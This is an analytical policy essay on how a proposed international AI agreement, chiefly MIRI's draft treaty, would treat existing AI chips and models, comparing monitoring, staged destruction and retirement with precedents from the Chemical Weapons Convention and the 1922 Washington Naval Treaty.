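Under the draft, owners keep their chips. Inspectors need access to them and need to see what the chips are doing, but this doesn't require a government to own them. Companies can keep renting out their chips and running existing models on them.

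Large data centres also stay where they are. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and its operator can usually add cameras, seals and guards without switching off its services. If inspectors can't secure a site, its chips have to move.

Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger facilities, because inspectors could not continuously watch thousands of small server rooms. Their owners would use the chips remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider very onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. The move would be harder on a university group that experiments on the hardware itself. The draft gives no general rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, so whether they have to move would presumably depend on whether inspectors could secure the building. The Technical Body can tell a party to consolidate further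 if its chips are in too many places. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

Moving the small clusters could take longer than finding them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the receiving facilities might need more data centre capacity, and 120 days is very little time to build it. They suggest that governments prepare the space, install security equipment and train staff before the agreement enters into force.

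### Two timetables that don't fit

Appendix D of the draft sets out a staged timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring. It starts with the largest, which are the easiest to find and could break the training ban soonest:

| Clusters larger than (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Time a cluster of this size needs to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
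| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Within two years | 2 years |

The deadlines closely follow the training times in the last column, so the smallest cluster in each band would have to register at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters in the same band could finish much earlier. One with 9,000 H100s would have until day 10 to register but could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 31 hours. Still, a few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so most capacity would come under monitoring in the first days, even though most clusters would not. Inspectors would go to the major data centres on day 1 to stop anyone from removing chips.

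This timetable contradicts Article V. A party that hadn't registered a cluster of 50 H100s by day 121 would breach the article but still be well within the appendix's schedule. The difference between reporting clusters and finding them may partly explain the gap. Under the appendix, owners must report from day 1 and reports should be complete by day 100, so the authorities could spend the rest of the two years looking for small clusters that nobody had reported. But Article V requires the party itself to locate every covered cluster within 120 days.

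The commentary on Article V describes staged deadlines as an alternative to the draft's single deadline and gives another set of dates, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and 30 more days for those above 10,000. It also warns that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Negotiators could keep the 120-day limit for declarations and allow two years for finding and moving small clusters that owners had failed to report. A party that overlooked a university cluster would then not be in breach four months after joining.

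### Existing models may go on running

The draft has no register of models and comes close to grandfathering existing ones. A party may keep and run every model that exists when the agreement enters into force, however much computation went into training it, and doesn't have to tell the other parties which models it has.

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so the drafters saw no feasible way to stop people from running them. Modifying a model substantially takes many more chips than running it, however, and the draft controls chips. So it limits further training:

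| Training compute (FLOP) | Further training of an existing model | First training of a new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Banned | Needs approval |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

Article II defines any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, which has a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, even if the developer uses exactly the methods of a first training run. Without this definition, a developer could take a frontier model from before the agreement and continue its original training for another 10^24 FLOP.

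The definition probably also applies to half-finished training runs. The weights that exist on the day the agreement enters into force would count as a model created before the agreement, so the developer could add at most 10^23 FLOP of training, which is only 0.1% of a run planned at 10^26 FLOP.

One odd consequence is that a developer with a small, harmless model from 2023 could give it only 10^23 FLOP of further training, but could train a new model from scratch with ten times as much. The developer loses little by having to start again. A more serious gap is that the ceiling applies to each run, and it is unclear from the text whether several runs on the same model count together. The approval procedure provides some protection. For training above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must show its code and data to the Technical Body, use only techniques on an approved list and get written permission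 from both American and Chinese inspectors. The Technical Body can also authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

Letting people run old models makes sense only if the models are safe enough. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that just using existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They added that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, an agreement would have to control inference too. Models have become much more capable since then, so this assessment would need to be redone before anyone signed.

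### Why compulsory, and why not destruction

Scher and colleagues argue against monitoring only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Their argument is convincing for a training ban. If the stock at entry into force is 40 million H100-equivalents, 1% of it is 400,000, enough for forty clusters that could each reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. Those clusters would be just as useful to a cheat if ten times as many monitored chips were built.

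The draft legally requires owners to declare their chips, because some would refuse to do so voluntarily. Even if every owner cooperated, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. A legal duty doesn't remove that suspicion by itself, but it makes an undeclared cluster a violation, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove that anyone used it for illegal training.

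A compulsory declaration is useful even if it is incomplete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that a cheating state might keep small secret data centres. It argues that monitoring would still stop people from using forbidden new algorithms on declared chips, which would very likely include those in all the largest data centres. A cheating state would then have to work with much less computing power.

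Destroying the chips would give the other parties more time to react if one broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft agreement keeps the chips, however. At the speed they assume, a state that expelled the inspectors could match Grok 4's estimated training computation in about two months with 100,000 H100s.

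They accept this shorter breakout time because they think parties can track chips and check what they are used for, and because destroying the chips would end the useful services that run on them. Continued use also gives countries a reason to join. A party keeps its chips and can buy more, while a country outside the agreement can't buy any from the parties. Non-nuclear states make a similar bargain when they accept inspections in return for nuclear material and equipment.

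The argument depends on monitoring that works on the chips people already own. Where it doesn't work, Article VII requires the operator to power the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. If inspectors couldn't tell training from inference on most old hardware, operators would have to switch off much of the world's AI under the draft, and the hardware would remain intact for a breakout. Scher and colleagues are optimistic about monitoring existing chips, but they also call research on verification "nascent".

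### Leaving the agreement

A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to move its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After it left, the other states could still act against it, including with military force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

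Without this rule, a state allowed to keep its chips could join the agreement, lawfully build up a large stock, and then leave with all of it. Scher and colleagues say the rule goes further than the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in past treaties. It also affects models, because the departing state has to help the others confirm that it can't deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds. These seem to include the old frontier models it was free to run as a member.

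It's hard to see how the other parties could enforce this against the United States, which has around 70% of the world's AI computing capacity on its territory and would have to export or disable about 30 million H100-equivalents. The draft doesn't explain whether a council member that had given notice of withdrawal would keep its veto over where the chips went. A president who believed the agreement threatened the country's supreme interests would be very unlikely to spend the next year dismantling its data centres. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite years of sanctions.

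They mention stronger options that they left out of the text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. They could make new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. All of these would work without the cooperation of a state leaving the agreement, which makes them more credible than a promise to disarm. Each would also require a government to let a rival disable some of its most valuable infrastructure, and a bug or a stolen key could disable it too.

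### What other drafts do

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations. Only the MIRI draft would consolidate existing chips into monitored facilities.

The proposals also differ on how large a cluster must be to require oversight. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others, would regulate computing capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second, which is about 100 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, also from 2025, starts at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s. Both would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. Small clusters are less able to exceed a higher ceiling, because 1,000 H100s would need more than thirty years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A less strict agreement can therefore leave many more of the existing chips unregulated.

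Miotti's earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is stricter about models. It would have states prohibit the development, "possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. It makes no exception for existing systems, so it would outlaw nearly all of today's leading models, including those that people have already downloaded. It would also require states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but doesn't define "large". MIRI's draft uses the same 10^24 FLOP ceiling but applies it only to new training, so it would not criminalize having an open-weight model on a hard drive.

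Inspectors could also focus on the companies that develop frontier models. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies of both countries. They could read internal messages, code and logs of chip use, but not change anything. Auditors would check the companies' declared computing capacity against chip makers' production and sales records.

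Whole-lab inspection wouldn't require anyone to move small clusters, and inspectors could check compliance with rules that a chip register can't cover, such as rules on which abilities a developer may add to an old model through post-training. However, the frontier developers use well under half of the world's AI chips. If a new firm took over a forbidden project that an inspected company had given up, and ran it on rented chips, the inspectors might learn nothing about it. An agreement could combine inspectors at the main developers with a register that covers everyone else.

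### Secrets and foreign inspectors

Monitoring on this scale would be very intrusive. Data centres hold customers' files, trade secrets and military information, and the draft gives inspectors a continuing presence in them. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

The draft includes some protection. Inspectors who review a training run may not take data or storage devices out of the building. Facilities that matter to national security can rely more on automatic monitoring and give foreigners less physical access. The second concession may be necessary to get militaries and intelligence agencies to agree, but a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would presumably do so at one of these facilities.

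The Technical Body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so a Japanese cloud company's register, with its serial numbers and network layout, would end up with two foreign governments. The register would also work as a list of targets, since Article XII permits cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres in extreme cases. Scher and colleagues regard this as partly an advantage, because a state whose chips are easy to disable has less reason to try a breakout, though a government that distrusted its neighbours might disagree.

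AI Frontiers argues that inspection would reveal little that rival states can't already obtain. Employees change companies and publish research, and a determined government can bribe staff or break into networks. This argument is reasonable for research ideas, which spread quickly anyway, but weaker for customers' data and military work, where owners keep secrets better and have more to lose. A company can also improve its security after a theft, but it couldn't lock out an inspector with a legal right to be there.

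Governments have accepted comparably intrusive monitoring before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site. International inspections are better precedents, because those domestic inspectors work for the host country. The International Atomic Energy Agency receives data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, and American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for years. But the missile inspectors made short visits, mostly to count a few thousand weapons. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have to stay and find out what commercial computers were doing every day.

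### Power in government hands

A government that knows where every sizeable cluster is, and can have one switched off, could use that power against political opponents as well as illegal training runs. Private ownership offers limited protection when the owner needs permission to move a chip. Only states can use the draft's dispute procedure, so a company or university that lost the use of its chips would have to rely on its own country's law, which might offer no remedy in an authoritarian country.

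Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the agreement in this way, but they think the alternative is worse. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the new powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. They note that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts exports and conducts extensive surveillance.

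How persuasive this argument is depends on whether one shares their forecast. People who expect superintelligence within a few years are comparing state control of chips with something much more dangerous, while those who think it is distant will compare state control with the present, in which thousands of organisations can use their own chips without asking anyone. Existing surveillance powers also offer doubtful reassurance, since many people think those powers already go too far. Foreign inspectors could make it harder for a government to run a secret AI project, but they would have no particular reason to protect citizens from their own government.

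The later an agreement enters into force, the more surveillance it may need to keep existing models in use, because those models may be more dangerous. Under the draft, inspectors mainly need to distinguish training from inference, which they can do without reading what people ask a chatbot. If the existing models were dangerous to run, inspectors would have to look at what people were using them for. Scher and colleagues accept that this would take more invasive measures and might not be possible.

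The draft also gives the United States and China a great deal of power over other governments. Only those two would sit on the Executive Council at first, and amendments would take effect once the council agreed. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP, even one by a French hospital, unless the Technical Body had made an exception. An earlier version of this provision, *Article IV* on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more lenient toward developers. It treated 30 days without a response from the inspecting agency as approval, although the agency could extend the period.

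In one respect this is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which never required the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of their own weapons programmes. The United States and China would have to register their chips and admit inspectors like everyone else. But a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, needs the council's unanimous approval. Either country could therefore use its seat to block one on its own territory, which a country without a seat could not do. The draft allows the council to expand, and states such as Japan, India or France might well demand a seat in return for handing over a register.

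## Destroying or retiring holdings in stages

An agreement could require its parties to destroy their existing chips and models, or take them out of use, by a series of deadlines. The Chemical Weapons Convention set such deadlines for destroying about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Destroying AI chips would be far more drastic than monitoring them, but would avoid some of the worst problems of monitoring.

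### The case for elimination

If the parties destroyed their chips, inspectors would need to watch each chip's destruction only once, instead of monitoring the chip for as long as the agreement lasts. After that, nobody would have to trust a sensor or worry that a future government might expel the inspectors and start training on those chips.

Destroying chips also limits how people can use existing models, which a ban on training doesn't. If some of those models were dangerous to run, the alternative to destroying chips would be the invasive controls on inference that Scher and colleagues warn of. With few chips left, nobody could run such a model at scale, so there would be much less to monitor.

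Improving algorithms are a further reason to reduce holdings over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. After five more years at that rate, about 40 chips could do the work of 10,000 today, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by restricting research, which is harder to police than hardware.

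### How much time destruction buys

The main argument for destroying chips is that it lengthens breakout time. A party that still has its chips only needs time to train. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a million H100s could match the estimated training computation of Grok 4 in under a week:

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^6 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 5 × 10^5 seconds, or about 6 days

In practice it would take longer, because developers have to prepare data, test the code and recover from crashes. Even so, other governments might have only weeks to notice, agree on a response and carry it out.

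The time gained by destroying the chips depends on what happens to the factories. Epoch AI's data suggest that manufacturers sold roughly 26 million H100-equivalents in the past year, or half a million a week. A leading-edge factory takes around three months to process a wafer, and installing the finished chips takes another three to six. A state with access to such a factory could resume training within a year.

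| What the parties have done | What a party that leaves must do first | Rough time to match Grok 4's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept chips running under inspection | Expel the inspectors | 6 days with 1 million H100s, 2 months with 100,000 |
| Destroyed the chips but kept the factories | Make and install new chips | 6 to 12 months |
| Destroyed the chips and the supply chain | Rebuild the supply chain | A decade or more |

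The last figure is Scher and colleagues' estimate. It seems plausible because a leading-edge factory takes years to build, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. But the same factories make processors for phones and laptops, so dismantling them would affect far more than AI. An agreement that destroyed AI chips and stopped the factories from making more, without dismantling the factories, would have a breakout time of months.

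Destroying only some of the chips gains very little time. A state with about 16,000 H100s would need a year to do a training run the size of Grok 4's. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents on its territory at the end of 2025, so it would have to destroy 99.9% of them to be slowed that much. For a run of 10^24 FLOP to take a year, it could keep only about 32 H100s.

Destroying declared chips makes an incomplete declaration more dangerous. Suppose every party destroys what it declared, but one has hidden 100,000 H100s. That party could train a model to match Grok 4 in two months, and the others would have no chips to respond with. If they had kept their chips under monitoring, they could at least resume their own training. The fewer chips everyone else has, the greater the advantage a hidden cluster gives, so the case for elimination is strongest if inspectors can be confident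 of finding hidden chips.

### Who has argued for it

One of the best-known calls for a shutdown is *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), an article for *Time* magazine by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wanted to end all large training runs and "shut down all the large GPU clusters". He also wanted a ceiling on training computation that would come down over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He might have exempted AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but not if this complicated matters at all.

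Shutting down a cluster doesn't destroy its chips, and Yudkowsky didn't say what should happen to them afterwards. He did write that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but he meant this as a way to enforce the ban.

Scher and colleagues concede, in response to an objection to their own plan, that keeping chips rather than destroying them may not be the best tradeoff. But because today's chips have such limited security features, they think gathering chips into monitored facilities is currently the only feasible option "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles". By that reasoning, destruction is the fallback if monitoring fails.

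Miotti's 2023 treaty draft would eliminate models above a threshold but not chips. It bans possession of these models, so a company that already had one would have to get rid of it, although the draft never mentions deletion. It sets no stages or grace period and gives inspectors no procedure for confirming that a model is gone. The closest provision is a duty to prepare emergency plans, for example for withdrawing customers' access to a dangerous model.

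Under the draft, the parties would also review the threshold at least once a year and expect to lower it as algorithms improve, so a model that was legal when the treaty took effect could become illegal to possess a few years later. The text would need a rule for converting between precisions, because Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but developers now do most of their training at 16 or 8 bits.

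### What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out its inspections. Article I requires each party to destroy the chemical weapons it owns, any others on territory it controls, and the plants that made them.

A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its weapons within 30 days of the convention entering into force for it. It must give the location of every store, a detailed inventory and a general plan for destruction, and list any weapons it has transferred or received since 1946. It must also report any weapons another state has on its territory and do its best to have them removed within a year. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for foreign-owned holdings, because American companies run data centres in many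 other countries.

From then on, the convention's verification annex (available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*) allows a party to move weapons out of a store only to destroy them. The party may carry out maintenance, but may not replace the chemical agent or modify the shells. Inspectors seal and count the stock, and can return to a store at 48 hours' notice.

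The annex divides weapons into three categories, each with its own timetable:

| Category | Contents | Start by | Finish by | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weapons using the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas | Year 2 | Year 10 | At least 1% by year 3, 20% by year 5 and 45% by year 7 |
| 2 | Weapons using other toxic chemicals, such as phosgene | Year 1 | Year 5 | Equal amounts each year |
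| 3 | Unfilled shells and specialised equipment | Year 1 | Year 5 | Equal amounts each year |

The slow start for Category 1 was deliberate. According to the annex, the order of destruction should protect every party's security, build confidence early on and let the parties gain experience. Destroying the first 1% shows that a party's plant works and that inspectors can monitor it, while every party still has nearly all its weapons in case another stops. Because each party destroys the same percentages, the parties with the largest stocks destroy the most.

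The deadlines count from 1997 no matter when a state joins, so a state can't gain time by joining late. States that joined after the first ten years had to destroy their weapons as soon as possible, in an order set by the OPCW's Executive Council.

A party that expects to miss an intermediate deadline can request an extension at least 180 days beforehand, but this doesn't move the final deadline. It can also request an extension of the final deadline, to no later than 15 years after entry into force. During that extension, it must report its progress every 90 days.

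Each party chooses its own method of destruction, except that it may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. The destruction must be essentially irreversible. Inspectors have access throughout the active phase of destruction and can check each delivery, watch the process, take samples and examine what comes out at the end. The party must notify them at least four hours before each shipment leaves a store.

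Production plants had to stop work immediately and close within 90 days, and the parties had ten years to destroy them. In "exceptional cases of compelling need", a party could ask to convert a plant to peaceful use. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian factory, and it remains open to inspection. The parties declared 97 plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23.

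Old and abandoned weapons have separate rules. "Old" weapons were made before 1925, or were made between 1925 and 1946 and are now too deteriorated to use. "Abandoned" weapons are those one state left on another's territory without its consent after 1 January 1925, such as the shells Japan's army left in China. The state that abandoned them must destroy them. Parties may leave out weapons they buried before 1977, if these are still buried, and weapons they dumped at sea before 1985.

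Drafters of an AI agreement could borrow some of these rules. A chip's age alone shouldn't exempt it, since an old chip that works can still train models, but exempting chips that fail a test of whether they still work would be reasonable. The exemption for weapons at the bottom of the sea reflects how impractical it is to recover them. An agreement could exempt open-weight models that people have already downloaded for the same reason, although those files, unlike rusting shells, are still easy to use.

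### How destruction went

The United States held the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons, and workers in Kentucky destroyed its final weapon, a sarin rocket, on 7 July 2023. By then, according to the OPCW (2023), inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. No treaty other than the Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction under international verification.

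Destroying the world's declared chemical weapons took 26 years, though the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed at most 15. Russia and the United States, which together had declared more than nine-tenths of the total, both missed the final deadline of April 2012, when Russia still had more than a third of its stockpile and the United States about a tenth. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 12 weeks before the 30 September target that Israel National News reports it had committed to meet.

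The delays came more from money and engineering problems than from bad faith. Russia was short of funds in the 1990s and reached the 1% mark three years late. In the United States, people living near the depots objected to incinerators, and the last two plants, which used other methods, started operating only in 2015 and 2019. The other parties decided in 2011 to let both countries continue, with extra reporting and visits, rather than treat them as violators.

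This patience was reasonable because inspectors could see the stockpiles shrinking and the remaining weapons were of little military use. The same patience would be much riskier with chips. If the United States had destroyed 90% of the 14 million H100-equivalents on its territory and then fallen behind schedule, the remaining 1.4 million could still match Grok 4's training in about four days.

The OPCW's total covers only what states declared. Inquirer News' *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* notes that some countries are believed to keep secret reserves, and Syria's declaration turned out to be incomplete. Four states had not joined the convention. Despite these gaps, the world has far fewer chemical weapons than it did in 1997.

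### The same timetable for AI chips

If the parties to an AI agreement applied the Category 1 percentages to 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number that companies had bought by the end of 2025, the result would look like this:

| Deadline | Destroyed so far | Left worldwide | Left in the United States | Left in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 3 (1%) | 200,000 | 19.8 million | 14.3 million | 2.0 million |
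| Year 5 (20%) | 4 million | 16 million | 11.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Year 7 (45%) | 9 million | 11 million | 7.9 million | 1.1 million |
| Year 10 (100%) | 20 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns assume that 72% of the chips are in the United States and 10% in China. The stock in late 2026 is probably larger, which would roughly double all the numbers.

The first step would achieve almost nothing unless production also stopped, because manufacturers now sell 200,000 H100-equivalents in about three days. The middle steps would lengthen breakout time only slightly, since even in year 7 both countries would have more than a million H100-equivalents. Nearly all the benefit would come at the very end, when the parties would also have the most reason to hesitate.

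Better algorithms could easily outweigh the reductions. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 11 million H100-equivalents left in year 7 could do about 1,200 times as much useful training as the 20 million could at the start. A slow timetable therefore only makes sense if the agreement also holds back research into algorithms.

Ten years may also be longer than a chip's working life. Many of the chips destroyed by the final deadline would already have failed or gone out of use. If production had stopped, waiting might achieve much the same result as destroying them.

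A much faster timetable looks physically possible. Chemical weapons were slow to destroy because they leak, explode and poison people, whereas a recycling plant can shred a server. The last phase in the table would require destroying about 10,000 H100-equivalents a day for three years. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so if all the chips were in such servers, they would weigh roughly 160 tonnes a day, compared with the around 170,000 tonnes of electronic waste the world throws away daily.

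Inspectors would still need to confirm that the chips going into the shredder are working chips and not dummies. They could check serial numbers and test a random sample before anyone signed the destruction certificate that the MIRI draft requires.

If the agreement counted chips, a party could meet its early targets by scrapping its least powerful chips first. Counting in H100-equivalents would largely prevent this. An Nvidia A100, the model before the H100, would then count as only about a third of an H100, in line with its computing capacity.

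The Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to destroy empty shells and weaker agents by year 5 and gives them until year 10 to destroy the most dangerous agents. Drafters of an AI agreement might also want to reverse that order and start with the largest chip clusters. Those clusters could break a training limit fastest, so destroying them first would reduce the danger sooner. But they also run the most popular AI services, so governments would probably fight hardest to keep them.

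### Weapons and ordinary industry

AI chips would be easy to destroy, unlike chemical weapons, but much harder to give up. The biggest difference is that hardly anyone needed the weapons. The US government decided in the 1980s, before the convention existed, to scrap most of its stockpile, and an editorial on VOA, its international broadcaster, called the weapons "obsolete". Nobody lost a service when the last rocket was destroyed. AI chips serve around a billion people, and their owners are still buying more as fast as they can.

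The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps useful chemicals legal by defining chemical weapons partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and has a type and quantity that fit that use. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine that would be illegal in a bomb. Article VI protects the right to make and trade toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine, subject to declarations and inspections for the riskier ones. Even for the most dangerous chemicals, a party can keep up to a tonne for purposes such as medical research.

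The parties therefore destroyed munitions and weapons plants but left the chemical industry running under inspection. An AI chip in a commercial data centre is more like a tank of industrial chlorine than a nerve-gas shell, because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. If drafters followed the convention closely, they would monitor most chips and destroy only those with no plausible peaceful use. It is hard to name such a chip.

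Supporters of elimination could reply that the comparison understates the danger. They believe a large AI cluster might cause a worldwide catastrophe within weeks, which a waterworks couldn't do with its chlorine. As with monitoring, how persuasive this is depends on how close one thinks superintelligence is, but elimination would require people to give up far more than monitoring would.

### Forms of retirement short of destruction

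The least drastic option is to switch chips off. Inspectors can then seal the equipment and monitor the electricity supply, since a large cluster draws megawatts when running. The chips keep much of their value if the agreement ends. But a party could break the seals and restart the chips within days or weeks, so powering down makes a violation easier to detect but delays it little. The parties could use it as a first stage, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention required production plants to be closed within 90 days and allowed ten years to destroy them.

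Disabling chips takes longer to reverse. For example, a party could remove the fast network links that join thousands of chips into one training cluster. Each rack could still serve customers, so this would turn a training site into an inference site.

A single rack is now powerful enough to weaken this approach. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips, with the combined computing power of about 180 H100s. On its own, one rack would need almost 90 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, but only about two months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Removing the links between racks would therefore help to enforce a high ceiling on training, but not MIRI's much lower one.

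Network cables are also easy to put back. The Chemical Weapons Convention's test for a converted plant would be a good standard. Applied to data centres, it would require a converted site to be no easier to use for large training runs than any other civilian site. To meet it, the operator would probably have to destroy the network switches and accept limits on buying new ones. Researchers are learning to train models over slower connections, so a conversion that works today might not be enough in a few years.

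A gentler alternative is to let parties replace chips that wear out but not add any. Their computing capacity would stay roughly constant, and existing services could continue. If the agreement let them replace only some of the worn-out chips, capacity would gradually shrink without anyone having to destroy a working chip.

### The battleships of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty combined several of these methods. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. Britain had good reason to want limits because it was nearly bankrupt after the First World War, according to the enthusiasts' site Naval Gazing (2018).

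The treaty names the ships each country could keep. FCDO (1924), the British government's edition, also has tables of ships to scrap. The American table lists 28, 13 of them still under construction. An AI agreement could similarly name the largest data centres, including unfinished ones, and specify what should happen to each. This would be practical for perhaps a few hundred sites, but not for every small cluster.

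*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, sets out two stages for scrapping warships. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the owner had to make a ship unfit for combat by removing its guns, ammunition, radio equipment and other essential parts. Within 18 months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or permanently convert it into a gunnery target. For chips, the first stage could be removing the network links and the second shredding the chips.

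The terms for some conversions were more generous. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty, each country could turn two existing battleship or battlecruiser hulls into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The treaty's stated reason was to save money. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Aircraft carriers soon proved more important than battleships, and in December 1941 the *Akagi* and *Kaga* were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. Drafters of an AI agreement could make a similar mistake if they let parties convert training clusters to inference and inference turned out to be the more dangerous use.

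The countries could generally replace a battleship only once it was 20 years old and, with a few listed exceptions, could not start building replacements for ten years. They also agreed to cap each fleet's total tonnage and to limit battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches. Without those limits, a country could have replaced an old ship with a far more powerful one.

A rule that let parties replace worn-out chips would face a more severe version of this problem, because each generation of chips is much more powerful than the last. Allowing one new chip for each old one would let computing capacity rise quickly. Requiring replacements to match the old chips in H100-equivalents would be better, but parties could still gain inference capacity by choosing chips with more memory and faster links. As with the battleships, the rule would need several limits at once.

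## How long old chips matter and whether they can be monitored

If today's chips stopped mattering within a few years, negotiators could perhaps ignore them and focus on new ones. Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one year to more than eight, partly because some people count until the chip breaks and others until it earns less than it costs to run. A party that wanted to violate an agreement would care mainly about whether the chip still worked.

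### How long chips last

The shortest lifespan estimate is also the most weakly sourced. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats an unnamed Google engineer's claim that a data-centre GPU may last only one to three years under heavy use, and five at most under light use.

A Meta study gives firmer evidence, having found an annual failure rate of 9%, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily in December 2025. The figure appears to come from a 54-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, in which faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused about 220 interruptions. Some of those chips were presumably repairable, so 9% may overstate how many fail for good. Even if every failure were permanent, at that rate about three-quarters would still work after three years and 62% after five.

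Some AI chips reportedly work for far longer than five years. Software blogger Sean Goedecke notes that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full use. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began selling in 2020. Both companies benefit if customers and investors think their hardware lasts, and Goedecke found little hard data to test such statements.

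A chip's market value falls much faster than its ability to compute. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the AFP report, says that AI chips lose 85 to 90% of their value within three to four years. A partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, cited in Tully's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (2026), similarly thinks the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working H100 can lose nearly all its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for the inference it produces, because its owner then has no commercial reason to run it.

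Companies also estimate a chip's useful life in their accounts so that they can spread its cost over that period. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), which argues that GPUs last much longer than critics say, reports that Amazon raised its estimate for servers from three years to four in January 2020. By 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet were using six years for servers and Meta five and a half, while Amazon had gone back from six to five for some of its equipment. A longer period makes current profits look higher, so critics such as the investor Michael Burry, who thinks two or three years is realistic, distrust these figures. Because the dispute is about how long chips stay profitable, treaty drafters can learn little from it about how long the chips will keep working.

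A state that broke an agreement could easily afford to run old chips that cloud companies no longer wanted. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a thousand H100s need about 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft. If each chip uses two kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the power bill for the forbidden run would be about $58,000.

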